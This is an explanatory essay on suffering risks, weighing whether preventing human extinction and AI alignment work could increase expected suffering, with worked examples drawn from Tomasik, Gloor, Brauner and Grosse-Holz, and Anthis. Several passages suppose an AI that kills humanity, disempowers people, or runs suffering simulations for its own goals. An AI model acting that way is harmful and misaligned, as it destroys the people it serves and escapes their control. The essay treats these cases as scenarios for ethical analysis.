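# Whether AI alignment and preventing human extinction could increase the risk of vast suffering

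## What are suffering risks, and how could preventing extinction make them worse?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, large compared with the suffering otherwise expected in the future. The term grew out of discussions about the long-term future that had focused mostly on human extinction. Many people in those discussions work on preventing extinction or on AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or people generally, want it to. They usually consider both kinds of work good on any reasonable moral view.

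Some writers who give priority to preventing suffering worry that humanity may multiply suffering if it survives and spreads through space, and that an almost aligned AI may cause more suffering than an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values. Brian Tomasik set out risks of this kind in 2013, and David Althaus, Lukas Gloor, Kaj Sotala, Max Daniel and Tobias Baumann later developed the subject. *‘S-risks’*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

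### Extinction, lost potential and vast suffering

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently lost most of what it could have achieved. The meaning of "potential" is still an open question. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys candidate definitions and asks, among other things, whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value.

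The definition of s-risk above follows the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The Center, a research group then called the Foundational Research Institute, objected that Bostrom's term groups futures full of suffering with futures that have nobody in them. It uses a relative threshold, under which an event counts if the suffering it would bring is significant compared with the expected future suffering that people can still influence. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) instead uses a fixed threshold of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

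The choice matters because future populations could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates of 10^25 minds around a single star and of tens of millions of galaxies that humanity could eventually reach. If one in a billion of the minds around one star were miserable, that would be 10^16 miserable lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive. A large civilisation could therefore pass the fixed threshold even if almost everyone in it was doing well. 80,000 Hours thinks that some future suffering is very likely, potentially on a scale far beyond anything so far, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction.

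Populations of this size would probably consist largely of minds running on computers. Baumann's (2017) *S-risk FAQ* gives the example of simulations complex enough to contain sentient individuals. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could host a mind that suffers, though Daniel (2017) says in *S-risks* that most contemporary views allow it in principle. The suffering could occur without anyone wanting it. These writers' closest precedent is factory farming, which exists to produce cheap food. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

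Extinction and vast suffering can occur separately or together, and the table below sorts five futures accordingly. The simulated aliens and the human "pets" come from *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an Alignment Forum wiki article by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish. The dictatorship is adapted from a scenario from 80,000 Hours.

| Future | Humanity dies out | Existential catastrophe | Vast suffering |
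|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone, and nothing that suffers on a large scale follows | Yes | Yes | No |
| A permanent totalitarian regime settles space and keeps its subjects in misery | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI keeps humans as "pets", with limited prospects but no great suffering | No | Yes | No |
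| An astronomically large population lives in space, 99% of it very well off and 1% suffering greatly | No | Disputed | Yes |

The last row is the hardest to classify. One per cent of an astronomical number is still astronomical, so this future contains an s-risk by either definition, yet many people would call it a triumph. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more lopsided example, in which an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and the Center counts the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk. Daniel first presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, then qualifies this with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who believes that the happiness outweighs the suffering could think such a universe fulfils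 humanity's potential. Whether an s-risk is also an existential risk therefore depends partly on how one weighs happiness against suffering.

### How much suffering counts

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of them leave room for other values, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) stresses. The best-known family is negative utilitarianism, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Negative utilitarianism* divides it roughly as follows:

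- On the absolute version only suffering counts, and happiness adds nothing to the value of an outcome.
- On the lexical version happiness counts, but only to break a tie between outcomes with equal suffering.
- On the lexical threshold version some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, while happiness can make up for milder suffering.
- On the weak version enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness.

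On the weak version, an outcome's value is H − kS, where H is the total happiness, S is the total suffering, and k is an exchange rate greater than one. In the future where 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly, the value per hundred people is 99 − k, assuming the happiness and suffering are equally intense. That is 89 for someone with an exchange rate of 10, who would welcome this future, but −1 for someone with an exchange rate of 100, who would prefer an empty universe. For someone who believes in a threshold, all that matters is whether the 1% suffer badly enough to cross it, because adding more happy people cannot outweigh suffering that severe.

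Some people reach similar conclusions through a view about creating new lives, which philosophers call "the Asymmetry". On this view, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. People who hold it don't have to give suffering more weight than happiness for those who already exist, and they may think extinction is terrible for the people it kills. But they don't count the happy generations that never exist as a further loss, and they do count future miserable lives as a reason for concern.

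The Center supports views of this sort with thought experiments. In one, a traveller can either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or rescue a thousand miserable ones on another, and many people would go to the thousand first. In another, a person must choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would choose the torture and the bliss, but the Center replies that being willing to accept this for oneself does not settle whether one being's happiness can make up for another's torture, because in that case the one who suffers receives no compensation.

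These intuitions are hard to turn into a theory. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge Hilary Greaves's point that it is very difficult to formulate an acceptable ranking of populations on which adding happy people is neutral. The versions that avoid this problem have the drawback of treating a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences at all. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2013 that negative utilitarianism is implausible. Knutsson (2016) answered that Ord made strong claims without pointing readers to the published work that challenges them. These disputes are far from resolved, but the arguments about extinction and alignment do not require any particular version of these views to be true.

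In practice, it is more useful to divide views more crudely into downside-focused views, which recommend making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused views, which recommend making very good futures more likely. Which kind a person holds depends on what they expect of the future as well as on their values. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, and most of them are upside-focused because they expect that the future could hold far more happiness than suffering. Without changing their values, they would become downside-focused if they came to expect a miserable future that nobody could turn into a good one. Someone who gives suffering a little extra weight could still be upside-focused if they were optimistic enough about the future.

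According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, work against extinction is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate between the two. The Center reports that some prominent effective altruists privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. It accepts a ratio above one, perhaps well above it, but considers a million far too high given how little anyone knows about the distant future. Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* goes further and disputes the common assumption that the long-term future has positive value on average. Forethought has no special focus on suffering, but its *Beyond Existential Risk* also questions survival as the sole aim, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

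### Expected suffering

Every argument about whether survival or alignment makes suffering worse has the same form. List the possible futures, give each one a probability p and an amount of suffering s, multiply, and add:

Expected suffering = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

An intervention that moves a probability d from future A to future B changes this sum by d × (s_B − s_A), whatever the intention behind it. People who prevent a pandemic to save lives also move probability from one set of futures to another, which can raise or lower the sum.

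Some invented numbers show how this works. They are not estimates of anything.

| Future | Probability | Suffering | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity stays on Earth | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Humanity settles space, and it mostly goes well | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Humanity settles space, and it goes badly | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Expected suffering is 1,004.3, nearly all of it from the last row. If a programme cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 19% and spread the extra percentage point over the other futures in proportion to their probabilities, expected suffering would rise by about 12.6. If a programme instead kept the chance of extinction the same and moved one percentage point from the bad settlement of space to the good one, expected suffering would fall by 99.9, about eight times the size of that rise. Abolishing all suffering in the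 future where humanity stays on Earth would lower it by only 0.3, which is why downside-focused writers concentrate on the worst futures and are less interested in perfecting tolerable ones.

The first result rests on two debatable assumptions. The first is that there is no suffering after extinction. The average across the three surviving futures is about 1,255, so if more suffering than that followed extinction, preventing extinction would lower the sum. The second is that the programme changes only humanity's chance of survival. If it also shifted about an eighth of a percentage point of probability from the bad settlement of space to the good one, the increase would disappear. Side effects of that size are easy to imagine. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that measures to increase global stability plausibly improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future that follows,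 whereas disaster shelters may lead to worse futures if the survivors rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races.

A large s in the last row also doesn't settle what anyone should work on. Daniel rejects the inference from "s-risks are the worst risks" to "preventing them is the best thing to do" because it leaves out how probable they are, how much anyone can do about them, and how many people are already trying to prevent them.

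### Two separate claims

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that humanity's survival raises expected suffering, mainly because survivors may colonise space. The second is that alignment work raises it, mainly through near misses, which are attempts that get human values mostly right but make an error that causes great harm.

Neither claim entails the other. The survival claim compares a future with humanity to one without it. An unaligned AI, such as one that only maximises paperclips, might wipe out humanity and go into space itself. Daniel points out that such a system could run sentient simulations or worker programs that suffer, purely to make more paperclips. Someone could therefore believe that surviving a pandemic would raise expected suffering and still want AI aligned, since an AI that cared about suffering would avoid much of this. Conversely, someone could expect a surviving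 humanity to relieve more suffering than it causes and still fear that half-successful alignment is more dangerous than none.

An abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* page leaves for further study whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering in expectation. The Center's beginner's guide argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI, and that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing them, which is a weaker claim than saying that such work does harm.

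Neither claim is enough to justify opposing the work. Expected suffering doesn't count happiness, living people's wish to go on living, or anything else someone might value, so only an absolute negative utilitarian would rank actions by it alone. Even they would have to consider how others would respond to being obstructed, and the Center urges people with suffering-focused values to cooperate closely with those working to prevent extinction.

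## Would a surviving, spacefaring humanity cause more suffering than it prevents?

Space colonisation is the large-scale spread of humans, their successors or their machines beyond Earth. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay first published in 2011 and revised until 2019, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that it would cause more suffering than it reduces. The estimate leaves out happiness and any concessions that people worried about suffering might win from the colonisers.

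### How colonisation could multiply suffering

Tomasik argues that for most of the ways space colonisers might relieve suffering, there is a related way they would probably add at least as much. For example, the philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would travel to other planets and relieve the suffering of wild animals there. Nobody has found any such animals, and any life on other planets may be closer to bacteria or plants than to animals that feel pain. Environmentalists might object to any interference, and other people might not want to pay for it. Spreading life from Earth looks easier, and we already know that Earth's animals can suffer. There may be many more planets that could support life than planets that already have it, and a capsule that seeds life is simpler to build than a probe that must find distant animals and help them.

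Even so, animals may be a minor part of the problem. Tomasik notes that making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, whereas he expects machines as intelligent as humans within a few hundred at most. A spacefaring civilisation may therefore need computers far more than habitable planets. Its scientists might simulate the evolution of life on many kinds of planet, including all the early, painful deaths. Rival powers might simulate wars in fine detail to work out how to win them. Engineers might also rely on suffering subroutines, which are small programs inside a larger system that learn from something close enough to pain to count as suffering. People might keep using such programs for profit or power even if they had qualms about them.

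Tomasik's most general argument concerns energy, and it would apply even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and humanity wanted to help them all. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A civilisation that ran its computers on just 1% of the output of a star like the Sun would have about 20 million times as much energy as reaches Earth. Total suffering would then rise unless each unit of energy produced about 20 million times less suffering in the computers than in nature. Tomasik accepts that the computers might produce extremely little suffering per unit of energy, and much of the later dispute is about how likely that is.

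Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction with buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A very few tickets win a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Some others bring a great deal of happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering overall, but they think a few unlikely futures account for most of the happiness, so the typical future is worse than the average suggests.

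Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ticket in a hundred brings 10,000 units of happiness and each of the other 99 brings 10 units of suffering. Together, the hundred tickets bring 10,000 units of happiness and 990 of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would gladly accept them all, even though 99 are bad, but someone who counts suffering eleven times as heavily would refuse. Althaus and Gloor advise people with suffering-focused values to reduce the number of bad tickets instead of buying as many tickets as possible.

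### Harm by action and harm by omission

Gloor calls a risk of vast suffering an s-risk "by action" if human activity would create the suffering, and "by omission" if the suffering would exist anyway and humanity would fail to prevent it. If humanity died out and left no machines behind, it could neither cause nor relieve suffering in space.

The balance therefore depends on how much suffering there is to relieve. The observable universe appears to be lifeless apart from Earth, so Gloor thinks that people who prioritise preventing suffering have more to lose than to gain from colonisation. Relieving distant suffering would also be harder than causing it, because people who cared about it would first have to gain lasting control of the future, whereas colonisers could cause suffering through carelessness alone. But a civilisation that never left Earth could still cover the planet with computers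 running miserable minds, and a compassionate AI might be able to bargain with AIs elsewhere in the universe to reduce suffering there. The comparison would also change if someone else colonised the same region in humanity's absence.

Gloor imagines two futures, each with a 10% probability. In "business as usual", life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is today, with its poverty, disease, factory farms and short-lived wild animals. In "astronomical suffering", colonisers fill space with minds that have little or no happiness, 90% of which suffer at medium intensity and 10% severely or unbearably. One group of altruists could turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise free of suffering, while another could make astronomical suffering slightly less likely.

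Let B be the suffering under business as usual and A the suffering in the astronomical case. Creating paradise lowers expected suffering by 0.1 × B. Moving one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual lowers it by 0.01 × (A − B), which is a larger reduction whenever A is more than eleven times B. Since A is spread over a large part of the universe and B over one planet, A would be vastly more than eleven times B.

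The same scenarios can be used to tell downside-focused views from upside-focused ones. For this test, all the scenarios are treated as equally likely, and an astronomical paradise as large as the astronomical suffering is added. A view is downside-focused if, on that view, the difference between business as usual and astronomical suffering matters more than the difference between business as usual and paradise.

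Gloor can only guess at the actual probabilities. He puts near-ideal futures, which might contain some suffering but would have close to the greatest possible happiness, at about 40 times less likely than all colonised futures with much less happiness combined. His own instinct was closer to 100 times, but he lowered the figure because other people are more optimistic. He would raise the chance of some kind of utopia, given colonisation, to perhaps 10% if, for instance, many countries banned factory farming within a couple of decades or the leading powers reached a far-reaching agreement on AI. He also considers futures as bad as his "astronomical suffering" scenario very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain some happiness.

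His pessimism comes partly from history. Competition, indifference, hatred of outsiders, war and sadism have all caused suffering on a large scale, and any of them could do so again in space. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. The real dangers are not independent and nobody knows how likely they are, but Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research in which people underestimated such combined chances.

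Gloor also guesses that a view is downside-focused only if it counts extreme suffering about 100 times, or maybe 1,000 times, as much as happiness optimised by future technology. He advises a lot of caution with such numbers, because nobody has experienced either extreme and there is no natural unit for comparing them. If they are roughly right, someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would have no clear reason to put preventing bad futures first. Near-ideal futures would hold so much happiness that even a small chance of one would be worth a great deal on that view.

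### The case for trusting our descendants

Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend a human future in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They begin by extrapolating from the present, but the result is unclear. There are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human, so a lot depends on how much a small animal counts. In their model, the future is good on balance if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, and bad if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth as much as a human by the first method but a thousandth as much by the second, which is enough for the suffering of small wild animals to outweigh human happiness.

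They then turn to what future people, or whatever other agents control the future, will want. They are interested in "other-regarding" preferences, which are wishes about the world that a person would keep even if the outcome did not affect them. They compare these with the preferences that we ourselves would have after ideal reflection, and distinguish three possibilities:

- If the preferences are parallel, future agents want what we would want.
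- If they are orthogonal, future agents care about things that leave us indifferent, and are indifferent to what we care about.
- If they are anti-parallel, future agents value exactly what we consider bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents who care about moral reflection to end up with values closer to parallel to ours than to anti-parallel, since they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence than we have. If values drift at random instead, or an AI with arbitrary goals takes over, the resulting values are much more likely to be orthogonal to ours than anti-parallel, because very few of the countless things an agent could value are the reverse of what we want. For example, an AI that maximises paperclips would not specifically aim to cause suffering.

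Future agents will also have powerful technology, so what they do on purpose could matter more than what they do by accident. A civilisation that wanted happiness could build minds designed for it. The happiness of such minds would far exceed any happiness or suffering in minds built for work with the same resources. Sadists could build minds designed for misery, and a faction might do the same to blackmail its rivals, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect much less of the future's resources to be used for this. They claim only that the rather good futures will contain more value than the rather bad ones contain disvalue, not that most futures will be good.

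Brauner and Grosse-Holz are also less worried than Tomasik about minds built for work. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance into a digital worker. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that engineers who cared even a little about suffering could avoid most of it and keep most of the output. They conclude that colonisation is bad in expectation only on relatively strong suffering-focused views, and good on the "majority, but not overwhelming majority" of views that judge the future by its inhabitants' welfare.

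Gloor agrees that extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people would aim for the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. The disagreement is mostly about suffering that arises as a by-product of other goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that orthogonal preferences were enough to produce factory farming.

They also try to estimate whether humanity might relieve more suffering than it deliberately creates, using what they call wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains a great deal that we would care about on reflection. In that case a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving existing suffering. They also assume that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on anti-altruistic ones. If that ratio is r, then as shares of all these resources:

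Relief = 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/r)

Harm = 1/r

With r = 40, relief comes to about 4.9% and harm to 2.5%, so humanity relieves about twice as much suffering as it creates. With r = 10, relief is 4.5% and harm is 10%, so humanity creates more than twice as much as it relieves. The two are equal at r = 21, and nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the true ratio is above or below that. The estimate also leaves out suffering that people create as a by-product of pursuing their own interests, including the suffering in simulations and subroutines that Tomasik describes, so it does not rebut his argument.

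### Why shared values might not be enough

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) thinks that Brauner and Grosse-Holz failed to consider many relevant arguments, and refers to a 2021 rebuttal by Anthony DiGiovanni. A critic can accept Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main prediction and still reject their conclusion, because future people might hold the values that most of us would reach on reflection, act on them successfully, and still produce far too much suffering.

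The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius drew attention to a problem with simply adding up happiness and suffering, known as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A happy world of 10 billion people with wonderful lives and no suffering, each worth 100 units, has a total of 1 trillion. A mixed world has 20 billion people in unrelieved torment, at −100 units each, and 4 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. Its total is 2 trillion, so it ranks above the happy world. Enough barely good lives will always produce this ranking, however good the lives in the happy world are and however many people the mixed world torments. If suffering counted ten times as heavily, the mixed world would need 22 trillion barely good lives to reach the same total.

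Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to prefer a threshold view, which holds that a future where trillions do well and billions live in torment is worse than an empty universe, regardless of total wellbeing.

The alternatives also have problems. If all suffering adds up, a large enough number of pinpricks is worse than torture. If there is a threshold, its defenders have to explain why happiness can make up for suffering just below it but never for suffering just above it. Arrhenius also proved that a set of principles, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true, so every theory violates at least one of them. People may also be poor judges of how much happiness trillions of lives would contain. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a good reason to take suffering-focused views seriously, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

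The complexity of human values is a problem even for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. Many who expect a good future believe it would need freedom, friendship, achievement, contact with reality and much else, and that leaving out one of these could spoil the rest. Suffering can occur without any of them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka considers a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure good but not very good, and a world containing only intense physical pain very bad. If he is right, a civilisation that fell slightly short of its aims could end up with little of value to weigh against the suffering it caused. The problem is smaller if simple happiness is good enough, since that may be no harder to produce than suffering, or if the rare futures that get everything right are valuable enough to make up for the rest.

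It is also uncertain whether moral reflection would lead people to reduce suffering. A civilisation that lasts and expands will tend to consist of people who want life to last and expand, and they may approve of filling the universe with life even if it causes great suffering. Past moral progress did not prevent new harms. Someone who predicted in 1921 that growing compassion would restrain human cruelty would have missed the rise of factory farming, and digital minds are even stranger to us than farm animals are. Greater intelligence may not help either, since, as Tomasik points out, many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and still eat meat.

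Anthis surveys the arguments on both sides, and many of them come in opposing pairs:

| Topic | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming each other and animals |
| Intentions | People tend to want good more than bad, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and novelty, and harm others to get them |
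| Evolution | It can favour altruists who care about later generations | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness, as in wild animals |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to protect their own interests | The most numerous minds may be small and powerless |
| Bargaining | Cooperation benefits everyone who takes part | Someone can threaten to torture simulated minds to extract resources |

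The same facts can support either side. Factory farming suggests that bad intentions are not the main danger, but people could end it and choose not to, which casts doubt on their good intentions.

Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores by different methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative about 40%, weakly positive about 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how his answer varies with the method, not the probability that the future will be bad. His scores are subjective and the arguments overlap, and he warns readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". The survey is better evidence of how little thought people had given the question. Anthis guesses that over 90% of the effective altruists focused on the long-term future he raised it with had never considered it. He prioritizes improving the quality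 of the future over increasing its expected population.

### Can later generations decide?

Uncertainty on this scale seems to favour survival. Later generations will know more than we do, and they can stay on Earth if they conclude that colonisation would cause too much suffering. Extinction would remove that choice. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and some people think it makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone with only 1% to 20% confidence in upside-focused views.

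Gloor replies that option value protects the futures that least need protection, because thoughtful, compassionate people who are willing to change their minds will avoid most of the suffering anyway if they control the future. The main danger, in Gloor's view, is that such people will lose control and whoever takes over will not use the option.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree, although they favour work against extinction. To reject colonisation for moral reasons, later generations would need good values, an accurate idea of what it would be like, and the self-restraint to give up its profits. They would also have to stop every group from leaving, because one could start it alone. A little progress on each of these requirements would not help if they still fell short.

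Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example with made-up numbers. They assume that, on reflection, we would have a 50% chance of adopting a suffering-focused view and a 50% chance of adopting a balanced one. They also assume that indifferent agents and good agents each have a 50% chance of controlling the future. The table gives the value of colonisation in each case.

| View we would hold on reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
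|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide against colonising |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If nobody can decide against colonising, the average is −3.75. If good agents can, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The option to decide against colonising is therefore worth 2.5 units, but the −100 remains and the average is still negative. A fuller model put option value at 0.07, on a scale where the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call option value "small" in their abstract and "fairly moderate" in the body of the article.

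Anthis considers the argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well. People who doubt that survival is good mostly do so because they doubt that assumption. Anthis adds that survival can also close off options, since an expansion would be hard to stop once self-copying probes were spreading through space. Tomasik expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, and that a fair number of those minds might suffer terribly.

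Some option value survives these objections. Later generations may learn, for example, that the universe contains more suffering than it appears to and that humanity could relieve it. Even careful people would have some risks left to reduce. Gloor accepts that this option value makes preventing extinction more valuable, and he thinks it is highly relevant for someone with reasonable confidence in upside-focused views. He denies that it can make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with very little confidence in them.

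### Farmed and wild animals

Unlike most of the minds in these arguments, animals already exist. Humanity's survival may not benefit them, even in the long run.

Factory farms depend on humans being in charge, so human survival adds to the suffering of farmed animals even if people eventually abolish the farms. Preventing an AI takeover has the same effect, since an AI that disempowered humans would be very unlikely to keep their farms running. If farmed animals have bad lives, human survival can benefit animals overall only if wild animals gain more than farmed animals lose.

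People might try to help wild animals, for example with vaccines or biotechnology. But few people today want to interfere with nature on a large scale, and a well-meant intervention in an ecosystem could easily backfire. Preventing human extinction might also prevent a catastrophe that would have killed wild animals too. That would benefit future wild animals only if their lives are worth living, which many writers on the subject doubt.

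A more popular argument is that humans help wild animals by accident. As people take over land, wild populations shrink and fewer animals are born into short lives of hunger, disease and predation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this decline to continue, and they expect fewer animals per human than today even if colonisers take wildlife to other planets. Matthew Adelstein defended a similar view in 2025 with about 65% confidence. It is hard to see why 65% is more reasonable than, say, 37%, which would support the opposite conclusion. A past trend may not last through changes as large as space travel and advanced AI. And if the human population grows enormously, the total number of animals could rise even with fewer animals per human.

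The effect of human survival on wild animals depends on how much difference humans make to them, not just on how many there are. Even a very successful programme to help them might reach only a small part of the wild, whereas human extinction would end animal farming completely. There is currently no good basis for saying whether human survival is good or bad for other animals as a whole. This uncertainty is no reason to think that survival is bad for them, but it undermines the claim that preventing extinction or an AI takeover is good for all sentient beings.

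Colonisation could outweigh all of these effects. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that people will spread wildlife to a million Earth-like planets, or simulate it on the same scale. The expected result is still one extra Earth's worth of wild animals. Someone who counts on humanity to relieve wild-animal suffering on Earth therefore has to be very confident that nobody will reproduce it elsewhere.

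## If humanity died out, what would take its place?

The answer depends on the catastrophe. A pandemic or a nuclear war might destroy civilisation but leave a few survivors, whose descendants could rebuild it. If nobody survived, another species on Earth or an alien civilisation might eventually settle the part of space that humans would have settled. An AI that killed everyone might settle that space itself.

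The same calculation works for any of these successors. Let S be the suffering to expect if humanity avoids the catastrophe, and r the probability that a successor colonises space after it. If the successor would cause m times as much suffering as S, the catastrophe leads to an expected r × m × S. Avoiding it lowers expected suffering only if r × m is greater than 1, or in other words if

m > 1/r

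If a successor is certain to replace humanity, preventing human extinction reduces expected suffering as long as the successor would cause even slightly more suffering than humanity would. If the successor has a 10% chance of appearing, it would have to cause more than ten times as much suffering as humanity would.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

Gloor guesses that a global nuclear or biological catastrophe would only delay space colonisation in about 80% to 93% of cases. He says extinction is the part of the subject he knows least about, and that he mostly relies on people who have studied it, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford.

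The main reason to expect recovery is that survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals, and plenty of metal that earlier people had dug up. A shortage of fossil fuels would slow their growth, but slow growth can go just as far if it lasts longer. They also would not depend on any one invention, since small improvements of many kinds tend to spread once somebody has made them. If the new civilisation collapsed too, its survivors could try again. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the first three succeeded would be 87.5%, provided that no collapse killed everyone or made the next attempt harder.

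Gloor suspects that his estimate looks high because experts on nuclear war stress that it could end civilisation and say less about the few people who would probably survive. Their survival would hardly make the disaster less terrible for everyone else, but it could make an enormous difference to the distant future. Most of his uncertainty is about unusual catastrophes that would kill everyone directly.

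The delay itself would have little effect on how much a spacefaring civilisation could eventually do, for good or ill. Galaxies last for billions of years, and Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a dark age of 10,000 years would reduce the total by about a thousandth of one per cent.

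Averting the catastrophe lowers expected suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation would cause more than 1/r times as much suffering as the present one. That means about 8% more if r is 93%, and 25% more if r is 80%. Suppose r is 90% and the present civilisation would cause 100 units of suffering. If a rebuilt one would cause 130, the catastrophe leads to an expected 117, so averting it prevents 17 units. If a rebuilt one would cause 105, the catastrophe leads to an expected 94.5, so averting it adds 5.5 units, even though the rebuilt civilisation would cause more suffering than the present one.

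Gloor also says that preventing all nuclear and biological catastrophes would make colonisation 10% to 20% more likely. This is true only if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe and a 90% chance of recovery from it, and humanity will certainly colonise space if there is no catastrophe. Removing the danger then raises the chance of colonisation by only half a percentage point. The probability of a catastrophe affects how much averting one would change expected suffering, but not whether the change would be an increase or a decrease.

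### Better or worse the second time

A difference of 8% to 25% is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how much suffering any spacefaring civilisation would cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the second attempt to go worse. Survivors competing for scarce resources might develop advanced AI in an arms race and make mistakes that nobody could correct. They might also have worse values. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that the present is an unusually promising period of social progress. Nobody understands well what drives this progress, so it might not resume after an interruption.

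Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. A catastrophe with survivors does less lasting damage than extinction, but it is much more likely. They think this benefit counts even on strongly suffering-focused views.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful about recovery. He would treat a successful rebuilding as recovering most of Earth's "altruistic potential", because he expects civilisations to reach good values as long as they keep reflecting on them. If suffering were all that mattered, this optimism would count against averting the catastrophe. A rebuilt civilisation about as good as ours would put m close to 1, below the break-even point.

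Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse under a new civilisation, though he isn't very confident and sees considerations on both sides. A shortage of fossil fuels might delay advanced technology until power was more evenly distributed, but it is unclear whether this would make arms races more or less likely. The new civilisation might be poorer than ours was at the same level of technology. It might also be older, which could make it more sophisticated but more conformist.

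Even if he is right, the average may not reach the break-even point. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rebuilt civilisation would cause one and a half times as much suffering as ours, and a 40% chance that it would cause half as much. The average is 1.1 times as much, which is enough to justify averting the catastrophe if the chance of recovery is 93%, but not if it is 80%.

Gloor tentatively concludes that, on downside-focused views, the higher chance of colonisation outweighs the gains in stability, values and protection against arms races, though he warns that new insights could change this. In the calculation, this amounts to assuming that m is below 1/r. It is hard to see how anyone could tell a civilisation 10% worse than ours from one 30% worse, so his conclusion is too uncertain to justify confidence in either direction.

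The type of catastrophe matters too. In a remark that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, Tomasik says he has become less hopeful that reducing catastrophic risks is good by the standards of pure negative utilitarianism, because some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a substantial chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of merely causing chaos and conflict. If a catastrophe left no survivors half the time, the chance of recovery would be at most 50%, so preventing it would reduce expected suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation would cause more than twice as much suffering as ours. Tomasik recommends that negative utilitarians choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

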